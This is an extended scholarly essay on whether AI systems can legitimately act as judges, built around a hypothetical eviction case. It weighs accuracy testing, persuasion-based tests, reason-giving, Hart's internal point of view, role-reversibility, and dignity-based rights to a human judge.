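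These arguments work well when the law supports only one result. If the tenant owed three years' rent and offered nothing, any competent reasoning would lead to eviction, and it would hardly matter what else had influenced the system. But she owes four months' rent and has a plan, so a good lawyer could justify either result. Something other than good reasons then has to decide the case, and here it was the attendance entry. The veto that Brożek and colleagues propose would not help her, because the rational part could easily produce two respectable pages in favour of eviction.

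Volokh gives motives some weight. He would condemn a judge who admitted to ruling to please voters. He says an AI judge has no "real views" to betray, so it can be neither sincere nor insincere. That may be true, but the attendance entry harms the tenant much as a judge's private grudge would.

His better answer is to test the program by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed, such as a witness's race, and seeing whether the result changes. If it does and the program cannot justify the difference to the evaluators, its developers must fix it. Human judges are hard to test this way, since they would remember the case. Such a test would expose the attendance entry without anyone having to look inside the machine, but only if the testers thought to change that detail. They would certainly try race and sex, but they might never try a stay in hospital.

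### Cheaper, faster and more consistent decisions

The practical case for AI judges rests on a comparison with the courts people actually face. The research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each default judgment. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, describes similar pressure at the American Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions. It had 23 members, each responsible for at least 1,304 appeals a year, or about five per working day. A single member usually decided the appeal and gave no written decision. In 2005 a federal appeals court complained that it had reversed the board, at least in part, in 40% of cases over the previous year.

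Volokh expects AI judges to give written reasons more often than human judges, who frequently rule in a single line, because nothing else about them would earn people's trust. A program that read every file and wrote a full opinion could improve on one-line rulings without being especially good. He also thinks technology is the only realistic way to make legal services affordable for many more people. For someone who cannot pay a lawyer, even a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than none. If AI made courts quick and cheap, he suspects those benefits would outweigh the public's unease about it.

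An AI judge would also have no friends among the lawyers and no election to win. It might well treat similar cases more alike than many human judges would, but it would repeat its mistakes just as consistently. If one program handled every eviction in a region, the attendance entry would count against every tenant who had missed a hearing while in hospital. Volokh concedes that hacking such a program would be far more profitable than bribing one judge, and that litigants might discover phrases that trigger its errors.

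Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, extends the practical case to oversight. He writes about American government agencies, not courts. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for judges, legislators and the public to check them. Procedures meant to solve this have piled up. Changing one limit, on fine particles in the air, took three years and produced 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could make the state "scrutable", or comprehensible to its overseers, who could use AI to search huge records and find the assumptions behind a decision.

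He would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow a new procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. If these rules applied to evictions, auditors might well find the attendance entry, since they can look for patterns across thousands of cases. The rules would help the tenant less, because an audit can show that a system is nearly always right without showing whether it was right in her case.

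### When persuasive text is cheap

Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, points out that legal systems have always relied on persuasive argument being scarce. Lawyers take years to train and hours to write anything, so arguing against clear law is seldom worthwhile. AI removes much of that burden, and its spread in Californian lawsuits suggests the change is well under way. Re warns that enough clever counterarguments can make an easy case look evenly balanced.

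He distinguishes reason, which shows what the facts and the law support, from rhetoric, which only has to persuade. In an example from his earlier work with Alicia Solow-Niederman, an AI adjudicator learns from social media that the losing party loves the Rolling Stones, so it tells him that he can't always get what he wants and plays the song. This may make the losing party feel better, but it doesn't explain why he lost.

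Re thinks readers might react in several ways. If both sides always had the best possible arguments, the stronger case might become obvious, and courts could help by having an AI write a dissent to every opinion. In the eviction case, the dissent might begin with the hospital letter. But readers might also split into camps, each convinced by the opinion written to suit it. Or they might stop reading opinions, knowing that AI can produce a good one for almost any result, and judge decisions by who won or who decided.

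Volokh answers worries about manipulation by pointing out that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, and he asks what more anyone could want than their acceptance of an argument. But those judges learned to resist human advocates, who could not write thousands of versions of a brief and submit the one most likely to work. His design also makes rhetoric more dangerous than it is when a human judge uses it. An eloquent judge can make a bad decision look better, but in his system the decision itself depends on which opinion is estimated to be more persuasive. Eviction could win simply because it is easier to write up. The opinion for it can rest on a tidy rent ledger, while the opinion for suspending the order needs a hospital letter and a guess about the tenant's recovery.

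Persuasion could still be a useful measure if the panel had the case file, plenty of time and the best available opinion for the other side. The test should probably also include polished opinions that rest on a known error. A program that passed would have shown much more than an ability to write well.

### Measuring accuracy when lawyers disagree

Hasday prefers to measure accuracy directly. He begins with baseball, where human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong and even people who oppose robot umpires concede that the robots are more accurate. A court has no instrument like baseball's radar for checking whether sixteen months is a reasonable time.

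He objects to Volokh that an opinion can be persuasive but wrong. In his example, a father is fined for pushing a pram through a park that bans vehicles. A brilliant opinion upholding the fine might move you from being certain the fine is wrong to thinking the case is close, while a one-line opinion cancelling it would not change your mind at all. The first opinion is more persuasive, but you still agree with the second. Volokh, however, counts only whether readers end up agreeing, and they agree with the one-line opinion, so the example does not quite work against him. The objection still holds, because a whole panel can agree on something false. Hasday also doubts that people would accept anyone's choice of experts.

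Bail looks more promising because many people agree on its aim, which is to jail as few people as possible before trial while making sure that defendants come to court and commit no crimes. Hasday cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime. Critics reply that the usual measures are wrong. Arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, and a missed court date counts as flight even if the defendant had a medical emergency, which is the same mistake as in the eviction case. If the measure contains the mistake, a system can score well by repeating it. Hasday concludes that very few areas of law have both an agreed aim and a good way to measure it.

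He therefore proposes counting how often higher courts agree with the AI and with human judges at the same level. On the immigration board, human and AI members would receive cases at random. A new panel of senior judges would then review a random sample, because the cases people choose to appeal may be unusual. This has advantages over the Henry Test because the reviewing judges would be deciding actual cases and the legal system already treats their answers as correct. But it still measures agreement among senior lawyers, so a program could do well by learning their prejudices. It also cannot test whether a trial judge was right to believe a witness whom the reviewing judges never saw.

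Hasday's other proposal is a program that predicts how each judge in a district would rule and follows the majority. It relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. Judges also share training and precedents, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

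Even counting the predicted votes is awkward. Suppose that judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, while C is certain to refuse it. A and B are each more likely than not to grant it, so a simple count of votes predicts that the motion will be granted. But if the court picks one of the three judges at random, as it would in practice, the chance of a refusal is five in nine.

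Hasday considers it an advantage that such a program could explain that it ruled as it did because most of the district's judges would have done the same. That explanation would be faithful, and the ruling might well be correct. But a tenant who argued that her illness was over would still not know what was wrong with her argument.

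## The view that a judgment must rest on the reasons it states

Hasday's vote-counting program can only give the tenant a prediction of what other judges would have done. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that such a prediction is the wrong basis for a judgment, even if it is never mistaken. In his view, a judge must decide on grounds that at least attempt to justify the result. He thinks AI systems cannot do this, however good they become, and that adding well-written reasons afterwards does not help.

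### The Martian and the syntax monster

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can predict the same behaviour in several different ways. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could forecast the closing value of the Dow Jones share index by tracking particles, whereas we would think in terms of brokers and bids. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines one of these Martians as a judge. Its universe is deterministic, so it can work out exactly which ink marks a human judge would have left on the page, and it issues them as its own judgment.

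He then invents a "syntax monster", which tracks patterns in text instead of particles. It predicts word for word what the human judge would have written, using the parties' briefs and a vast body of earlier writing. He stipulates that both creatures are always right.

Suppose the judgment is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only reply that, given how particles were arranged, the court's printer would have printed that judgment. The monster can only reply that certain patterns of characters regularly go with certain others. Neither reply tells Tom why he ought to pay. He could make the same complaint about a human judge whose only explanation was that she had missed lunch. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

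The monster could do some other jobs well. It could replace an economist who makes daily market predictions, because those rest on causes and correlations. A newspaper could print the monster's version of tomorrow's book review instead of waiting for the critic's. Judging is different because people expect judges to reach the right result on the right kind of grounds.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

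1. In any desirable legal system, a judge must decide on a normative basis, meaning something that bears on what ought to happen, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value.
2. A physical cause or a statistical correlation is not a normative basis. It may predict a judgment or explain how it came about, but it does not even attempt to justify it.
3. AI systems produce their outputs from correlations, perhaps with some causal inference, and better technology will only make those outputs more accurate.
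4. Attaching reasons to an output does not change the basis on which the system produced it.
5. AI systems therefore cannot give valid judgments in any desirable legal system.

### What the argument concedes

Many objections to AI judges depend on their mistakes or their opacity, so engineers might one day answer them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives up both objections at the start. He allows that an AI judge can be perfectly accurate and fully transparent, in which case the tenant would see clearly that it had evicted her on the basis of correlations. He also sets aside John Searle's Chinese room, the best-known argument that a program can handle language without understanding it. For his purposes, he says, we may assume that the machine fully understands the meaning of its judgments, and it may be conscious too.

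He also does not say that a judge has to be human. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he had already questioned the objection that AI judges are unsuitable because they can never be subject to a judgment themselves. Avery (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. He calls transparency, accuracy and accountability the "easy" problems, since we can at least imagine solving them, and asks whether law made by machines could have the legitimacy of human law even if they were solved.

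If the argument is sound, it counts against some existing practices as well as future ones. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions payment orders that judges in many jurisdictions simply copy from software, and says lawyers have every reason to object to them.

### The reply to Volokh

Volokh asks only for supporting reasons, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that these are too easy to produce. If the Martian issued an order without reasons, a clever onlooker could still write a good justification for it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it makes no difference if the machine writes the justification itself. He requires the judge to have actually decided on grounds of the right kind, and the existence of a good argument does not meet that requirement.

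*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examines experiments in which language models interpret legal texts. It argues that a system can produce persuasive, law-like rhetoric without the hard work of legal reasoning, and so rejects enthusiasts' view that persuasive output proves the process was principled. The article contrasts such rhetoric with computer code, which people value for what it does.

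Volokh could accept all this and still propose dropping the requirement, since fast, accurate and nearly free judgments would be worth more. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that human judges' reasons often fail to justify a result completely, and that if anything makes up for this, it is the legitimacy of a process that decides cases on reasons. A court that decided by correlation would lack that legitimacy. Many cases also have no single right answer until a court gives one, and the eviction case may well be one of them. In such cases, the court's order is right partly because it came from a process worth choosing, and he does not think anyone could defend choosing correlation over reasons.

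The point about cases without a single answer is strong, because Volokh's test helps least in those cases. But whether a process is worth choosing surely depends on its delays and errors as well as on how it treats reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that courts are slow because governments underfund them, and that we could fix this without giving up any ideals. That is probably true, but it is little help to people whose courts are still underfunded.

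He also considers a compromise in which a human judge checks each AI decision. If she decides the case afresh, the AI decision is redundant. If she does so only on appeal, he expects every loser to appeal on the ground that the first decision had no proper basis.

### A very low bar

Ebrahimi Afrouzi is careful not to hold machines to a standard that human judges fail to meet. He accepts that much judging is shallow and formalistic. A judge who applies a rule without considering its purpose still passes his test, because "there is a rule that you must pay" is the right kind of answer to Tom, even if the rule is pointless or corrupt. Judges may also rely partly on correlations, as they do when they take an offender's record as a sign that he may offend again. A decision fails only if its basis contains nothing normative. Even a tyrant's whim passes, since it is an answer to why Tom should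 pay, though usually a bad one.

His standard is so low that it is hard to accuse him of romanticising judges, but this also makes it less clear what the tenant gains. She would hardly prefer a tyrant's whim to an accurate and transparent machine, yet only the whim passes his test. He can say that passing is only the minimum and that a good court must do much more, but a low standard is also easier for a machine to meet.

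### Paar on deciding and giving reasons

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, defended a related view in 2026. She starts from the premise that deciding a case and giving reasons for it depend on each other. A judge may not order a result that she cannot justify in the way the law requires, so the duty to write reasons limits what she can decide. She must also decide by the standards she will later have to cite. If a judge decides on other grounds and finds the legal reasons afterwards, those reasons are, in Paar's view, mere pretence. Paar concludes that whoever decides a case must also justify the decision.

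The system in the eviction case fails this test, because one part produces the score and another writes the two pages. Paar's principle also poses a problem for a human judge who makes up her mind and then has a language model write the reasons.

Paar's further objection to explainable AI is that a judge must explain her decision herself, actively and in ordinary language. Publishing a system's code or training data gives people only what Paar calls "passive insight". She compares it to letting the parties read the court file, from which they might learn a good deal without anyone telling them why the judge decided as she did. Paar is also not satisfied with a second model that imitates the first, although it does generate explanations. She admits that language models come closer, since they can write an explanation that an ordinary reader can follow.

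Paar rejects them anyway, because she thinks they cannot assess witnesses, interpret rules or do the other work that the explanation is supposed to report. Her most interesting example is discretion, which the tenant's judge would need in deciding whether sixteen months is a reasonable time. In Paar's view, the judge has to settle such a point by her own reflection, even if a colleague settled a similar one last year. A system trained on past judgments tends to filter out the differences between judges as noise. If it then inserts the most probable answer, it exercises no discretion of its own and only copies other people's.

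Paar's argument, unlike Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, depends heavily on what AI can do now. She accepts that if a system could master both the facts and the law, it could also write them up, so the link between deciding and giving reasons does not by itself exclude machines. If a single language model read the tenant's file, weighed it and wrote the judgment, the same system would both decide and give reasons. Paar would then have to show that the model had not really weighed the file, and on that question she and Ebrahimi Afrouzi rely on an older philosophical distinction.

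### Following a rule and merely matching it

A tenant gets her wages on the last day of each month and pays her rent the next morning. Her lease requires payment on the first, but she has never read it. Her payments match the rule, but she is not following it. If a new lease moved the due date a week earlier, she would still pay on the first and be late every month.

This distinction goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a version of it central to his theory of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some earlier writers had treated statements about legal duties as predictions that officials would punish people. Hart objected that such theories left out people who use the law as a guide. An observer can record how often men take off their hats in church and predict that the next man will too. Someone who accepts the rule takes off his own hat because of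 it and thinks others should too. Hart called this attitude the "internal point of view".

The Martian and the syntax monster are perfect observers in Hart's sense. They can predict everything that people who accept a rule will do, but they never use the rule themselves. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that they cannot follow rules even mechanically. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, had raised the same doubt ten years earlier, suggesting that an AI might be able to perform a judge's duties yet be unable to follow rules or adopt the internal point of view.

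Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that people can take the internal point of view, and so accept a rule, without believing that the rule is morally right. For example, a judge may apply the law only to collect her salary. As Shapiro reads Hart, accepting a rule means being committed to a pattern of conduct. People who accept a rule intend to conform to it, criticise those who don't, treat such criticism as legitimate and use words such as "ought" and "wrong".

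The scoring model does none of this except produce outputs that sometimes match the law. A language model is harder to classify. It can identify the omission in an eviction order that ignores the rule on suspension, state that the court ought to have considered the rule, and correct its own draft when a reader finds the same fault there. This is much of the outward pattern that Hart described. Whether it amounts to acceptance depends on whether acceptance is just a stable disposition to behave in these ways or requires an underlying attitude. Shapiro refers to both a disposition and an attitude, and Hart was writing about people.

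Philosophers disagree about what rule-following is in humans, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a puzzle from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so you should have answered 5. All your past calculations fit both rules, and the puzzle is to find a fact about you that shows which one you were following.

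You might say that you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. The sceptic replies that you are finite and have no disposition towards numbers too large for you to handle, so she can invent a new "quus" that differs from addition only for those numbers. Appealing to a general instruction in your head doesn't help either, since she can reinterpret that too. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and philosophers have proposed many ways to avoid it.

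So nobody can look inside a judge, find the rule-following and then note that the machine lacks it. Wittgenstein's views may still count against machines. According to *Robots and Rule-following*, he held that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history, and he considered a machine's history and environment as well as its behaviour. Critics of AI judges could at least investigate that history and environment. But this objection differs from Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, because a machine with the right history might be intelligent.

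### Does all AI only correlate?

The weakest premise is that AI systems do nothing but correlate. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates this in his thought experiment, writing that the Martian and the monster judge as they do because he has supposed that they are capable of nothing else. He makes a similar assumption about real AI, and says that an artificial judge with a normative basis would be pure fiction, about as useful to discuss as an omnipotent magical creature. But people can study language models, so how they reach their answers is partly an empirical question.

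Ebrahimi Afrouzi does argue for the assumption. He thinks that when we say an AI system decides something, we are speaking metaphorically and mean that it predicts what humans would regard as right. His example is software that flags hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2023 that people are more lenient when asked whether a post breaks a rule than when asked whether it has the feature the rule prohibits. Software trained on answers about rule-breaking therefore matches human moderators better. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says this makes it a better predictor but still only a predictor, and he expects the same of every future improvement.

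This describes the scoring model in the eviction case well. Its score of 78 is a forecast of default, and the model did not use the rule on suspension to produce it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits his argument to systems that learn from data, so it should not apply to a program that follows fixed rules. For example, a court's software might grant default judgment whenever a claim meets every item on a statutory checklist, without relying on any correlations. Some of the payment orders he condemns may come from such software, and it is hard to see what is wrong with their basis by his own low standard. He might treat the software like a traffic light, which on his account decides nothing, because the law is what requires drivers to stop when the light is red.

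Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a more serious problem for him. Suppose that such a model reads the tenant's file and at first leans towards eviction because she missed the hearing. It then writes that she was in hospital, and that missing a hearing for that reason is no evidence that she will not pay, and it recommends that the court suspend the order. Suppose also that if someone deletes the passage about the hospital and lets the model continue from there, it recommends eviction. In that case the passage helped to produce the first recommendation, and it states a good legal reason.

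Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably reply that the passage only changed the probabilities of the words that followed. That may be so, but his test requires only that the basis of the decision include some normative material, and here it seems to. He could insist that the model merely reacts to the passage and does not treat it as a reason, but then he would need to say what treating something as a reason involves. The obvious candidates are understanding it and accepting it as a standard. He has already granted the machine understanding, and if he requires acceptance, he returns to the disputes about Hart and Wittgenstein.

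The example assumes that the written reasoning affects the answer, and experiments suggest that sometimes it does not. When it doesn't, his criticism applies in full. His conclusion therefore rules out only the AI judges whose stated reasons don't affect their answers, rather than every AI judge in advance, and identifying them requires testing each system.

### Predicting and reasoning

Calling a system predictive describes its task but not how it performs it. The best way to predict the total that a careful accountant would write under a column of figures is to add them up. Similarly, a system might predict a good judge's ruling by working out how long the tenant needs to clear her arrears and then checking whether the reasons for her default still apply.

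Ebrahimi Afrouzi rightly warns against the opposite mistake. Dennett observed that we can describe even a thermostat as if it had beliefs and desires, but the convenience of that description does not show that the thermostat has any. Similarly, we can describe a language model as reasoning or as predicting words, but being able to describe it either way does not show whether it reasons.

The claim that all AI predicts what humans would think right is also no longer accurate. Developers now train language models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward correct answers whether or not a person would have given them. Law has few such problems. A model's training in law depends mostly on what lawyers have written or approved, so his description is probably more accurate there than elsewhere.

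### The parallel with brains

If correlations cannot be the basis of a valid judgment, how can electrical activity in a judge's brain? Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers first that this objection proves too much. If human judges lack a normative basis too, we have a reason to distrust all courts but no reason to replace one kind of judge with another. That is fair up to a point, but if both kinds lacked a normative basis, we would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as accuracy and cost, which is roughly what Volokh wants.

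His main answer is that the comparison mixes up two levels. A judge's neurons correspond to the current in a computer's circuits, and the judge's conscious reasoning corresponds to the computer's statistical processing. He locates justification at the second level, where the judge weighs reasons and the computer finds correlations.

This answers the crude version of the objection, but it assumes that a machine has only two levels. A language model has circuits, the arithmetic they run, the word predictions the arithmetic produces, and the argument the words form. He needs a reason to stop at statistics for the machine if he moves up from neurons to reasoning for the judge. He says that normative reasoning cannot be reduced to the activity of neurons, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of circuits, and he claims a widespread consensus for the point about minds. But a few pages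 earlier he says that his argument makes no assumptions about how brains work, and he allows that a machine might be conscious. If justification happens in conscious reasoning, it is unclear why a conscious machine could not justify its judgments.

He could still be right that judges weigh reasons and machines do not, but the comparison of levels does not show that. Showing it would again require evidence about what particular systems do.

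### Juries

Juries convict people of murder without giving reasons. Jurors may vote the same way for different reasons, and in many countries their deliberations are secret. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this a powerful objection, and the only one he may need to keep worrying about.

The leading European case is *Taxquet v. Belgium*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2010. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a former government minister and attempting to murder the minister's partner. After a trial of more than two months with seven co-defendants, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury, four of them about Taxquet. The jury answered yes to all four, and Taxquet complained that he could not tell why.

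The Grand Chamber confirmed that jurors need not give reasons if other safeguards, such as the judge's directions, precise questions or an appeal, protect the accused against an arbitrary verdict and let him understand the verdict. In an earlier French case, against Maurice Papon, the Court had found the jury's answers to 768 questions sufficient. Taxquet's jury answered only four questions about him, which were brief and the same for every defendant. He could not tell from them which evidence had counted against him or why the jury thought the killing was premeditated. He also had no ordinary appeal, so the Court found that his trial had been unfair. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), where a jury had again decided on guilt, the European Court of Human Rights found the safeguards adequate and the trial fair.

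Ebrahimi Afrouzi sketches three possible answers to the jury objection without committing to any. One is that juries decide questions of fact, and only questions of law need a normative basis. A juror would then be like the economist, whose work the monster could do. He accepts that AI systems could then serve as jurors and says this may not be terrible. But this answer would be bad for the tenant, because whether she is likely to pay is largely a question of fact, and the scoring model harmed her by predicting it. Jurors also do more than find facts, since they must apply legal categories such as premeditated murder to them.

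Another answer is that each juror has a normative basis for her own vote, even if the jury as a whole has none. We could then justify the verdict either by requiring less of valid decisions or by pretending that the jury had a single basis, much as we treat a company as one person with responsibilities. But once the law allows this fiction for juries, a defender of AI judges will ask it to allow the same fiction for AI.

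His remaining answer concerns the reasons a judge may construct for a verdict afterwards. They resemble the reasons a machine attaches to its output, but the verdict had real grounds in the jurors' minds, even if those grounds were secret and differed from one juror to the next. This answer fits his theory best, because the theory was always about the basis of a decision and not about whether anyone can see it, but it also means that a defendant has to take that basis on trust.

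If none of these answers works, he would limit his argument to trials without a jury, which would still cover the eviction case in most countries. The Strasbourg judges, though, wanted Taxquet to be able to work out why the jury had convicted him, and they were willing to accept precise questions and answers in place of reasons. An AI judge could answer 768 questions in a few minutes. If the answers were faithful, the tenant might learn more from them than a defendant learns from most juries. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would still object, because he would regard every answer as based on correlations, however much she learned.

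## The view that a judge must be a person who can answer for the decision

Juries trouble Ebrahimi Afrouzi because they decide without giving reasons. They are much easier to defend if what matters is who decides, since jurors and defendants might have been in each other's place. On this view, judging is a relation between persons, so a machine cannot make up for not being a person by producing better output. Its supporters disagree about why the judge must be a person. Some want a judge who could herself face judgment, some want a judge who takes responsibility for the decision, and some think the parties have a right to be heard by another human being.

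### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgment that will survive better technology. They expect the common argument that humans catch disastrous errors machines miss to weaken as machines improve, so they start from democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, those who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, so that judge and judged could always have swapped places. They call this "role-reversibility". A juror who convicts a thief knows that she might have been in the dock if her life had gone differently, and this makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They don't claim that juries came about for this reason in any strong sense, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping them.

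A scoring model cannot fall behind on rent or be evicted. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, so they do not exclude machines permanently.

This argument depends very little on whether the judge understands the case. A machine could grasp perfectly how the rent ledger, the hospital letter and the rule on suspension fit together, and it would still be the wrong judge because it has nothing to lose. But being exposed to judgment would be pointless if it meant nothing to the judge. Suppose a court promised to delete its AI system if the system ever broke a contract. The system would then be formally liable to judgment, but unless deletion mattered to it, it would never think "that could have been me". So the argument still seems to require the judge to understand what it is like to be judged.

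That kind of understanding might make a judge merciful. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture, which UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises with the weaker claim that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice.

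The lecture defines mercy as undeserved and not fully explainable by legal rules, which leaves limited room for it in the eviction case. If the tenant is likely to clear her arrears in a reasonable time, she has a good legal argument for suspending the order and hardly needs mercy. If she isn't, a judge who suspended it out of pity would be bending the rule at the landlord's expense, and would struggle to justify that in written reasons. Judges usually have more freedom to be merciful in criminal sentencing.

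Some human judges also make kinds of decisions that they are not exposed to themselves. A judge who owns her house is unlikely to face eviction for rent arrears, though she could become a tenant. American citizens on the Board of Immigration Appeals rule on other people's deportation but cannot be deported. Saying that deportation law would apply to them if they were foreigners does not distinguish them from a machine, because eviction law would also apply to the machine if it were a tenant.

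Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, if the aim is to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear, it might be enough to require the officials who commission the system to appear before it like everyone else. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would not readily accept this substitute, because they regard their reason as deontic, meaning that it holds even if machines produce better results by every measure. But the less role-reversibility benefits the people in court, the harder it is to justify asking a tenant to accept more mistakes for its sake.

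### Someone to own the decision

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether English courts should enforce the output of a fully autonomous AI system in a construction dispute. He expects such systems to become more accurate than many human decision-makers, so his argument does not depend on their making errors. He argues that a legitimate decision needs a responsible human author, someone who can own the result as her judgment and answer for it, and a process that the courts can supervise. In his view, wisdom, empathy and moral imagination make judging admirable, but a tribunal need not prove that it has them. Nor must it always give reasons, since English law lets the parties to an arbitration agree that the award need not contain any.

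The obvious objection is that judges rarely bear the consequences of their mistakes. Immunity protects them from being sued, even when they are accused of relying wholly on AI. Meliniotis replies that liability and responsibility are different things. Immunity exists so that judges can think independently, without fear of a claim for damages. The judge still puts her name to the decision, and she can take criticism of it and do better next time. This distinction is fair, but it gives the tenant little, because she can blame the judge but cannot sue her.

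Meliniotis does not list understanding as a condition, but his argument seems to need it. He objects strongly to human adjudicators having AI summarise the submissions, pick out the issues and draft the reasons. By the time the adjudicator starts thinking, the system has chosen which delays matter and which notices are central, and people find it hard to set aside such a first impression. He fears that the adjudicator will go from author to editor, and then to "mere publisher". He would let AI correct typing and arithmetic and, at most, help to word conclusions that the adjudicator has already reached.

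For any of this to matter, owning a decision must take more than signing it. The judge must also have worked it out, because a judge who has to go back to the machine to find out why she ordered an eviction can't really answer for it. On this version, understanding matters as part of being answerable. This standard is much more demanding than "a responsible human author" suggests, and many decisions made without AI would fail it. For example, a judge who signs a default judgment after someone else's four-minute check is also publishing a decision she didn't work out.

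Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, treats thinking as central and as a duty that officials cannot delegate. His main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to "obtain an understanding of the facts and circumstances" in the representations. Justice Kiefel added that someone who reads only a summary is considering another person's view of them.

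So at least one body of law, unlike the European rules, directly requires understanding. But the judges were interpreting a statute that gave the job to a minister, so the case does not show that a parliament could never give such a job to a machine.

Pasquale applies the point to Nevada, which planned to cut the work on unemployment benefit rulings from three hours to five minutes by having a Google system draft them. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. Pasquale thinks checking the draft for errors would not be enough, because a ruling should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case. An AI system has no felt, bodily experience, and he thinks such experience gives a decision-maker some understanding of what a refusal would do to the claimant.

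Here understanding has a value of its own, beyond helping the official answer questions later. It also differs from the understanding in the working definition. A judge can see that the hospital letter explains the missed hearing without ever having been ill. Having been ill might help her imagine losing a home while recovering, though the law may give her little scope to act on that.

Pasquale allows some exceptions to his demand for a human thinker. He accepts an automated decision when a camera films a car passing a red light, or when someone applies online for a fishing licence, as long as the person can appeal to a human reasonably soon. An eviction is well outside these exceptions.

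An institution might answer for the machine instead. Meliniotis calls this a legal fiction, because a developer or a court service is not the moral agent who made the decision. But the law often uses such fictions. In *Ruiz Torija*, Spain had to answer in Strasbourg, rather than the judges in Madrid. Institutions can pay compensation and reopen cases. They can also repair a fault that has affected thousands of people, which no single judge can do.

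An institution cannot easily believe the reasons it gives. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Meliniotis wants a decision-maker who can say in good faith that the decision is her best judgment of what justice requires. People who think responsibility is mainly about putting things right will find institutions good enough, and perhaps better than judges, but people who think somebody must have meant the decision will not. The tenant has reason to want both redress and a sincere decision-maker, but if she has lost her flat because of a wrong database entry, a court service that finds the error and compensates her is surely worth more than a sincere judge who never noticed it.

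### Dignity and the right to a human judge

The dignity argument is based on what the parties are owed. Article 6 of the European Convention does not say that a tribunal must be human. Zou and Lefley (2025), in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, propose interpreting the article in light of human dignity, which they take to include protection from dehumanisation. An AI judge could dehumanise people by failing to hear them or by depriving them of human judgment and empathy. Zou and Lefley conclude that this "thicker" reading strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process.

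Farooqui reports in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* that the council representing Europe's bar associations called in 2021 for a guaranteed right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has told the General Assembly that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. Farooqui also cites Marcin Górski's argument that an AI court could never be independent because it remains a tool of whoever designs and controls it.

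These statements do not bind courts, and Farooqui notes that European courts have not yet heard a case about an AI judge. The Convention's drafters assumed in 1950 that judges would be human. They may have thought a human judge essential, or the question may never have occurred to them.

Understanding matters most directly here, because hearing someone largely means understanding what she says. A scoring model that receives only "attended: no" has not heard the tenant, but a language model that answered her argument about her illness might hear her better than a tired judge at the end of a long list. If dignity required only that the decision-maker take in what people say, a good enough machine could meet that requirement. But Zou and Lefley's references to human judgment and empathy suggest that they also want another person to recognise her as a person. That recognition would require understanding,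 but it would also have to come from a person, so no improvement in the machine would help.

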